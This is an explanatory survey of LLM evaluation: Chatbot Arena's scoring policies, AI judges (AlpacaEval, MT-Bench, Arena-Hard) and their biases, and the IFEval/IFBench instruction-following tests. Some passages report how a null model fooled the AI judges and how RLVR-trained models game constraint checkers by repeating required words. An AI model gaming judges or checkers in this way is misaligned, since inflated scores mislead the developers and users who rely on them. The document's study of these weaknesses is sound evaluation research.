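According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 the site began to give less weight to battles between models that appeared often, and it tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version.

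This removes only part of the luck if the earlier votes stay in the calculation. An excess of 15 points on 1,200 votes then shrinks to about 5 points after 2,400 new ones, and further votes would reduce it more.

In its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), Arena states that every developer may test several variants and promises to publish a list of retired models. A company that wants a public score before its model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time, but the policy does neither. Developers still receive the results privately and can withdraw a model before testing ends.

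### A business with ten million users

In 2025 the researchers turned the project into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). It raised $100 million that May at a valuation of $600 million, then $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion (Bort, 2026, *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*). In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

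Arena's income comes from paid evaluations and had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena therefore sells services to companies whose models it ranks. It publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations but not every vote.

Arena (2026) counted more than 10 million monthly users in mid-2026 and 82 million votes in total. The text leaderboard, which continues the original ranking, grew from 5.8 million votes in April 2026, according to MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), to 9.2 million on 22 November. Part of that growth came from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which the site has turned into battles since March 2026. It began counting votes from these battles in May.

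These new battles introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both by adding variables to the regression, as it does for style.

Arena has also added leaderboards for harder tasks. Arena Expert, from November 2025, uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts and separates models more sharply, according to the company. Code Arena has models build websites and applications. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, follows models through tasks with many steps and records signs such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to correct the model. It originally also counted how often a model tried to use a tool that did not exist, but Arena dropped that measure in November because leading models now rarely do this, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release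 Notes* (2026).

Arena's Alignment Index ranks models based on failures such as unauthorised actions. Arena first relied on users to object when something went wrong, but they missed some of the failures. In November 2026 it switched to AI judges from several companies, which read each sampled session in full. The new method found more failures but left the order of the models largely the same.

### Ratings at the top

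On 22 November 2026 the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard were within 26 points of each other, from 1,527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 1,501. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model would beat the tenth in only 54% of battles, and the second, which it led by 7 points, in 51%. Each model would need roughly 19,000 votes for a 7-point lead to be statistically significant.

Ratings also differ little between cheap and expensive models. In Arena's 2026 comparison of scores and costs, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,506 and cost $40 per million tokens, while GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a rating of 1,475 and cost $0.21. At those ratings, voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 in 54% of battles between the two, though it costs about 190 times as much.

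The leading models may be about equally good at everyday chat. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February, had 1,503 points in November, one more than Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, this looks more like stagnation than saturation, because the scale has no maximum. Harder prompts or more careful voters could still separate the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters have become more demanding over time, but they apply their higher standards to both answers in a battle, which does not necessarily widen the gap between them.

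Companies still use the ratings in their publicity, though not always prominently. LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* shows that xAI reported a score of 1,483 for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which joined the leaderboard in November 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead opens by highlighting FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a security test. The model still appeared on Arena's coding, agent and text leaderboards that month, all within about a week of each other.

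## AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard: AI judges in place of human voters

A new model needs more than a thousand votes on Chatbot Arena before the standard error of its rating falls to 10 points. Developers cannot wait for that many votes on every version they try during training, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) rules out live voting for this purpose because of its cost. Developers wanted a quick substitute that would rank models in roughly the same order.

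An AI judge was far cheaper than human ones. Researchers at Stanford University released the AlpacaEval test in May 2023. Crowd workers cost about $300 and took about ten hours to compare 1,000 pairs of answers for it. GPT-4 did the same job for under $14 in 24 minutes, according to the AlpacaEval documentation.

### One comparison in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts from several public collections, including the small sets that the Self-Instruct and Vicuna teams wrote. EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0* reproduces one prompt, which asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. GPT-4 Turbo, the fixed baseline in the test's second version, answered with an introduction, a numbered list beginning with Sarah Jessica Parker, and a closing remark about Broadway as a proving ground.

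Suppose the tested model instead names five actors in a single sentence. The program shows both answers to the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, in random order and asks which is better from a human point of view. The judge replies with a one-letter label, and the program reads the probability it gave to each label. If the short answer's label had a probability of 30%, the tested model earns 0.3 for this prompt. With pᵢ as the result on prompt i, its score is

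win rate = (100 / 805) · Σ pᵢ.

A model as good as the baseline therefore scores 50%.

The AlpacaEval team checked its first judge, GPT-4, on about 650 pairs of answers that four crowd workers had each compared. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. But a rule that always picked the longer answer reached 62.2%, only 3.5 points below a single worker.

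### MT-Bench and agreement with people

The Vicuna Team wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as coding, role-play and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a new version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each reply from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 marks. In the first results, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39, GPT-3.5 7.94 and GPT-4 itself 8.99.

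*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments of answers from six models with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. This became the main argument for AI judges, since a substitute for human judges can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

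The 85% figure covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons, because the rest were ties or cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the models, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. When a developer compares two versions of the same model, agreement is usually at the lower end of that range.

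Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If each side won half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so chance alone does not explain the low values. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Judges and people may therefore disagree mostly about which answers are equally good.

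### Position, length and family

To measure *position bias*, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer 75% of the time. Among the 21 judges from 2024 to 2026, the bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time instead of half. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Testers can cancel most of this bias by running each comparison in both orders.

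*Length bias* is harder to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. Zheng and colleagues isolated it by adding a reworded copy of the list to 23 answers that contained one. This made the answers longer but no more informative. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs with a clear difference in length, compared with 64% for crowd workers. More recently, Norman and colleagues found a correlation of no more than about 0.01 between length and verdict for all 21 judges, though they used only one judging prompt.

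Judges may also favour their own model family. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Dubois and colleagues later had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it. It also gave three other models win rates about 7 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so perhaps 6 of the 12.8 points were favouritism. All three judges still ranked GPT-4 Turbo first.

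AI judges also had trouble grading mathematics. GPT-4 judged ten questions twice each, with the answers shown in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, the number fell to three.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts:

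P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x],

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The first term is the difference in overall strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The third term allows for the difficulty γ_x of each prompt, which affects some models more than others.

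The team estimated prompt difficulty using all models together, then fitted the other weights separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged.

The length-controlled win rate comes from setting d to zero. Because tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and the score is the average of what remains:

LC win rate = (100 / 805) · Σ logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

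For example, suppose the strength and difficulty terms for one prompt add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.6. The regression predicts a 55% chance that the long answer wins, since logistic(0.2) ≈ 0.55. Without the length term, the chance falls to 40%, since logistic(−0.4) ≈ 0.40.

To see how easily a developer could move the score, the team asked the same models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The win rates were, in per cent:

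| Model and type of score | Brief | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
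| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points, and length control reduced the difference to about 10. Even a perfect correction might leave some difference, because a very short answer may omit something the user needed. With length control, Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when prompted for detailed answers than for brief ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-controlled score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

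The correction also changed the leaderboard. A preference-tuned open model from Snorkel AI had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the Snorkel model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

Length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the narrower range of scores in the table is stronger evidence that the method worked.

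### Arena-Hard and WildBench

Many of AlpacaEval's prompts were too easy to distinguish good models. Arena-Hard, which Berkeley researchers released in 2024, uses harder prompts from Chatbot Arena's own visitors. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and text in other languages than English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities:

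- a specific request
- specialist knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- a real-world use

The team kept prompts with at least six of these, dropped topics with a low average, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 1,000 verdicts at a cost of about $20.

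Li and colleagues also proposed two ways to evaluate such a test. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For *agreement*, a pair counts as 1 if the test and Chatbot Arena both separate the models and put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. For 20 leading models, the results were:

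| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

MT-Bench had nearly the same rank correlation as the other two but separated only 43 of the 190 pairs, while Arena-Hard separated 166. Two of the agreement figures are higher than the separability figures above them, which is impossible under the definition if every pair counts. The team may have averaged only over pairs that Chatbot Arena separated.

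Arena-Hard's best-known figure, 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking, comes from a comparison in which the team corrected both rankings for style and used only Chatbot Arena's votes on hard English prompts.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) objected in *WildBench* that over 57% of Arena-Hard's tasks were about coding and debugging, while AlpacaEval had more than 20 requests for recipes. WildBench has 1,024 tasks from people's conversations with ChatGPT, with each type of task about as common as it was among users' requests. It also gives the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. Its checklist covers whether the essay is long enough, includes those references and discusses the role of young people, among other things.

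WildBench compares each model with three baseline models of different strengths. To reduce length bias, it can count a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters.

### What correlation with human votes can show

The teams that built these tests cited correlation with Chatbot Arena as evidence that their scores were valid. A high correlation supports using a test to predict the site's ranking, but its size depends heavily on which models are compared. Very unequal models are easy to put in the right order, so leaving out the weakest usually lowers the correlation. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 in its own team's comparison of 38 models, 0.92 in the Arena-Hard team's comparison of 20 leading models, and 0.89 in WildBench's comparison of top models. WildBench used a different type of correlation, so its figure is not strictly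 comparable. Each team also found that its own test matched Chatbot Arena best.

A judge biased toward long answers can still rank models well. Raw AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, even though asking a model for more detail could raise its score by 14 points. In an earlier check on nine models, the Vicuna Team's judging method had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking while choosing the longer answer 74% of the time. A judge that rewards length will rank models correctly as long as better models also write longer answers, but the ranking becomes less reliable once developers train for length.

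Chatbot Arena's voters overlook factual errors and like long answers, so a judge that matched their votes perfectly would have the same faults. Dubois and colleagues call the site a "silver standard" for this reason. To show that a test measures accuracy, its makers would have to compare its verdicts with answers that someone has checked for correctness.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how badly the link between score and quality can fail. They submitted a "null model", a program that returned the same text to every prompt, whatever the prompt said. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its results were:

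| Test | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers had not used the tests' own prompts to prepare the text, so keeping the prompts secret would not have stopped them. A person would have seen at once that the text answered nothing. Correlations computed from ordinary models cannot reveal this weakness, because those models' outputs respond to the prompts. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers before accepting a surprising score, although the result does not suggest that the leading models on these leaderboards got their scores by cheating.

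### How repeatable the verdicts are

Arena-Hard's second version, which replaced the GPT-4 baseline with OpenAI's o3-mini, is still in use. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, took one model's answers to 500 of the benchmark's prompts and ran the same judge on them three times without changing anything. The total score ranged only from 52.8 to 54.0, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another. Most of the changes cancelled out, as between the first two runs, when 56 prompts moved in favour of the tested model and 49 moved against it.

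Even the small change in the total affected the model's ranking. It came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 under Arena-Hard's own scoring method. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the score fell by about 4 points.

Adding more prompts does not remove every error of this kind. Anand separates the error in a model's score into parts, of which the most important here are

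V_prompts / n + V_judges / k,

where n is the number of prompts and k the number of judges. V_prompts reflects how much a model's relative performance varies between prompts, and V_judges how much it varies between judges. With one judge, the second part stays the same however many prompts the test has. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than the test could reliably detect.

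This applies mainly to tests that score each answer, as MT-Bench does. When judges instead compared pairs of answers in both orders, they agreed much more about which models were stronger, and a single judge was enough.

### Why the tests aged

As models improve, they beat a fixed baseline so often that it becomes hard to tell them apart. AlpacaEval's first baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, and GPT-4 soon won 95.3% of comparisons with it. Suppose one model beats such a baseline 95% of the time and another 97%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the second should win about 63% of direct comparisons with the first. On 805 prompts, that 13-point lead over an even split would be more than seven standard errors, while the 2-point gap against the old baseline would be only about two. AlpacaEval switched its baseline to GPT-4 Turbo for this reason, but newer models overtook that too.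 MT-Bench's scores did not depend on a baseline, but GPT-4 started within about a point of the maximum.

The models used as judges also become outdated. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt got 56.6% right, little better than guessing. In the later tests by Norman and colleagues, which used a different prompt, GPT-4o got 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96%. A newer judge can therefore grade difficult answers much better, but its scores can't be compared with those from the old judge.

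Meanwhile, developers had learned what kinds of answers the judges scored highly. Dubois and colleagues found that open models that had been through preference tuning lost the most from length control, which fits the suspicion that they had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers. In Cohere's experiment, training on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses similar prompts.

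Although the leading tests now consist of professional tasks, some model developers still use AlpacaEval. Lambert's late-2025 figures on the noise in Olmo 3's tests include a version labelled AlpacaEval 3, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points between runs.

### Rubrics and panels

AI judges are more common than ever, but testers now tend to give them more guidance. A *rubric* lists what a good answer must contain, much as WildBench's checklists do, so the judge answers several narrow questions instead of choosing the better answer overall. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a series of judges built to work with explicit rubrics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that rubrics and longer reasoning make judges more consistent. If a rubric is incomplete, however, the judge will consistently overlook whatever the rubric omits.

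Testers also combine the verdicts of several models, an approach that *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tried on Arena-Hard's prompts. In the Arena-Hard team's trial, adding Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4 Turbo raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.97, but Gemini alone reached 0.95. The benefit can be larger for tests that use marks. Anand estimates that two judges marking 30 MT-Bench questions are as reliable as one judge marking 77. In Anand's data, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family, so three judges from one company provide less independent evidence than three from different companies.

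## IFEval and IFBench: checkable instructions and training to the test

A program can check whether a model followed some instructions, without a human voter or an AI judge. For example, it can count the words if a user asks for fewer than 50. IFEval, which a team mostly from Google released in November 2023, contains only requests with such instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted a test that anyone could reproduce, because human raters were slow and expensive and an AI judge could be wrong.

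The team defined 25 types of *constraint*, or requirement on the form of an answer, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, an exact number of bullet points, all capital letters, or output in JSON, a data format that other software can read. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more constraints. The team attached constraints at random, used a language model to find illogical combinations and reword the remaining prompts, and checked every prompt by hand. The rewording was meant to stop a model from doing well just because it knew one phrasing.

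### One answer and its four scores

Suppose a prompt asks for a short birthday message that contains no commas and ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, "Happy birthday from all of us!" on the second, and the postscript on the third.

*Strict* scoring checks the answer exactly as written. The ending is correct, but there is a comma after "Sure". *Loose* scoring repeats the check on eight versions of the answer: the original, and versions without the first line, the last line, the bold and italic markers, or any combination of these. A constraint counts as met if at least one version passes, and without its first line this answer has no commas. The four scores for this prompt are:

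| Score | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Per instruction (share of constraints met) | 50% | 100% |
| Per prompt (100% only if all constraints are met) | 0% | 100% |

Loose scoring keeps a harmless introduction from failing an answer, but it also passes some answers with real mistakes. If the limit is 50 words, it accepts a 54-word answer with five words in the first line, because removing that line leaves 49.

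In the first results, GPT-4 scored 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per instruction under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Developers differ in which of these scores they report. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model, most earlier work gives the strict score per prompt. The start-up Liquid AI averages all four, according to its model's listing on Ollama, a site for downloading models. For GPT-4 that average is 81.3%, 4.4 points above the strict score per prompt.

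### How developers used IFEval up

The program that grades IFEval can also grade training data, and the list of constraints is public. Nvidia used both, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The company took prompts written by a language model and added constraints chosen at random from IFEval's templates. A Python program could then sort the answers into correct and incorrect ones for preference tuning.

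Such training can be done without any IFEval prompts. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024), which describes another training method based on code checks, reports finding no word sequences shared between its training data and IFEval, and concludes that contamination was not a concern. But searching for shared word sequences cannot detect practice on the same types of constraint, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would call training on the test task.

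By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* reports 86.2% for a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 2026, about 5 points above GPT-4's original result on the same average of four scores. The model is far behind GPT-4's successors in other respects, scoring 14% on the 2025 AIME papers.

The best models were close to the maximum score. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected some faulty or ambiguous prompts and then measured 95.9% for GPT-5 and 95.6% for the runner-up, a difference of one or two prompts.

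To test whether such scores hold up under small changes, Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of every prompt. The variants reworded the request, added a harmless extra instruction or changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of a prompt in only 78.4% of cases. A lower score is expected, because passing all ten versions is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. The result shows that GPT-5 is not perfectly reliable, but it is not evidence that the model had overfitted to the original wording.

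### IFBench: new constraints of the same kind

A better check for overfitting is to change the types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types. One requires the answer to contain two statements for every question it asks. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, added these constraints to unpublished user requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. People checked that each constraint suited its request, and the final test has 300 prompts.

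Several leading models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Small models also did much worse than on IFEval, as the figures on Liquid AI's page show (in per cent):

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 86.2 | 47.3 |
| Granite-4.0-h-1b | 80.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 |

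Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints. But they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, so models' lower scores on it are not enough to show overfitting.

A comparison of two training methods is stronger evidence. The team trained the same model on the same prompts and constraints, once with DPO and once with RLVR. The RLVR version led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%), a gap that chance could easily produce with 300 prompts. So most of RLVR's advantage on IFEval did not carry over to new constraints.

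Even the numbers in a constraint affected scores. In another experiment, the team trained one model on number ranges that did not overlap with those in IFEval. For example, it was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on IFEval's ranges. Training on a wider range that included IFEval's worked about as well as training on IFEval's range alone, and often better.

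### Obeying the constraint or doing the task

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried to train a model that would do well on both tests. They started from a version of Tulu 3 8B already trained with instruction tuning and DPO. For RLVR, they added several constraints to each ordinary request, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types that do not appear in IFBench. A program rewarded the model for each constraint it met.

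The middle column below gives the result. The last column comes from a second run, in which a reward model also scored how well the answer served the request.

| Test | Before RLVR | Constraint checks only | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is far more than chance would explain, so training on some constraints improved performance on others. The new training constraints covered counting, copying and formatting, all of which IFBench also tests. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU fell by only 1 to 2 points.

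The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares whole answers, is also too large to be due to chance. It suggests that the training made the model worse at ordinary requests.

One prompt given to the trained model asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, four keywords and the word "interview" at least five times. The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over. A program that checks only the constraints would not penalise the repetition.

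Sometimes a constraint conflicts with the task, even for a careful writer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model can write a usable recipe that breaks the rule, or follow the rule and write a poor recipe. Many models tend to write the usable recipe, while those trained with RLVR on constraints tend to follow the rule.

The reward model in the second run was meant to balance the two. An answer that met constraints earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost most of the gain on IFBench. The remaining gain of 4.5 points is not quite significant by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The second run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a typical run in the paper, so longer training might have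 improved the result.

### Ten months in the index

Along with IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues published their 29 training constraints, the programs that check them, and training prompts. This allowed other researchers to repeat the experiment and developers to prepare models for the test. By December 2025, Nvidia had trained the models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) with this material and 60,000 prompts of its own that used IFEval's constraints.

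Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index on 5 August 2025. On 11 May 2026 Ai2 (2026) published an article explaining why the index used the test. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench "due to saturation", saying it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The firm was moving the index towards longer tasks that use tools, but promised to keep running IFBench on new models.

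In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page still listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. With 300 prompts, scores at that level must differ by about 4 points for the difference to be significant, so the test could not rank these three models.

The evidence suggests that this is what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation rather than saturation. The distinction depends on how close 83% is to the highest achievable score. The leader fails about 50 of the 300 prompts, and people had checked all 300 for conflicts between request and constraint. A later test reused 54 of the 58 constraints and kept only tasks where a strong model had satisfied them within eight attempts. These facts don't prove that all 300 original prompts are possible, but together they make it unlikely that the highest achievable score is as low as 83%.

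IFBench can also still distinguish between weaker models. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a report on a small model for voice assistants, further training raised the IFBench score of Google's Gemma 4 E4B from 42.8% to 63.8%.

### Conversations, rubrics and unusual requests

Most IFEval and IFBench prompts contain one or two constraints in a single message. Real users also add requirements during a conversation, and companies that build products on a model give it standing rules in a *system prompt*, text the model receives before the user's first message. Most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 add one or more of these complications.

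MultiChallenge, from Scale AI, tests whether a model remembers instructions, uses earlier details, stays consistent and edits the right version of a text over several turns. When it appeared in early 2025, no leading model reached 50%. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge Update* later put Gemini 3 Pro first with 65.7%. Gupta and Siegel (2026) had by then switched to a new AI judge and revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous, so the two results are not directly comparable.

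*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, added system prompts and rubrics. Experts wrote its 1,645 prompts and a rubric of criteria for each, and an AI judge checks the criteria one at a time. A model passes a prompt only if its response meets every criterion. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-message prompts, but 73.9% of those with instructions from earlier turns and 72.8% of those with rules in the system prompt.

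*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) went further by setting 10 to 40 criteria for each of 75 prompts. The tasks resemble office work, such as scheduling under many restrictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 40.4% and GPT-5.4 passed 4.9%.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the difference between those two. If each prompt had 20 independent criteria, a model that met 95.5% of them would pass about 40% of the prompts, and one that met 86% would pass about 5%. This scoring helps separate strong models, but a model with a low score may still follow most of its instructions. With only 75 prompts, the top seven models, which scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, are too close to rank.

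*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require models to do things training usually discourages. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using paragraphs or a list. In another, it must answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly. Among the models compared, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but 15th on Inverse IFEval. The team compares its questions to an IQ test, which can be informative without resembling daily life.

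One category of *Inverse IFEval* fits the benchmark's purpose less well. In one question, the model has to choose how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days, one at 36 a day and the other at 40, but none of the four options is the correct 1,520. The model should point this out, which is useful but closer to catching a mistake than to following an instruction.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, places one to three IFBench constraints in conversations of four to ten user turns. The model writes only the last reply, which must satisfy every constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average for 14 models was 25.1%. For most models, the success rate with three constraints was only about a third of the rate with one. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, and models broke early instructions no more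 often than recent ones. So in these conversations the models had trouble combining instructions, not remembering them. In SEQUOR, a test with conversations of 50 turns, accuracy did fall as the conversations went on.

*ComplexIF* also has a second part with rubrics, in which Claude Opus 4.6 came first. That lead needs some caution because the same model wrote the tasks and rubrics and was one of the three judges, and the team kept only tasks the model had solved. Changing the judge moved scores by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking.

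The best published results on the main tests are:

| Test | Date of result | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse IFEval*, English | September 2025 | o3 | 75.7% |
| AdvancedIF | November 2025 | GPT-5 | 77.9% |
| MultiChallenge, revised | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.7% |
| ComplexConstraints | June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% |
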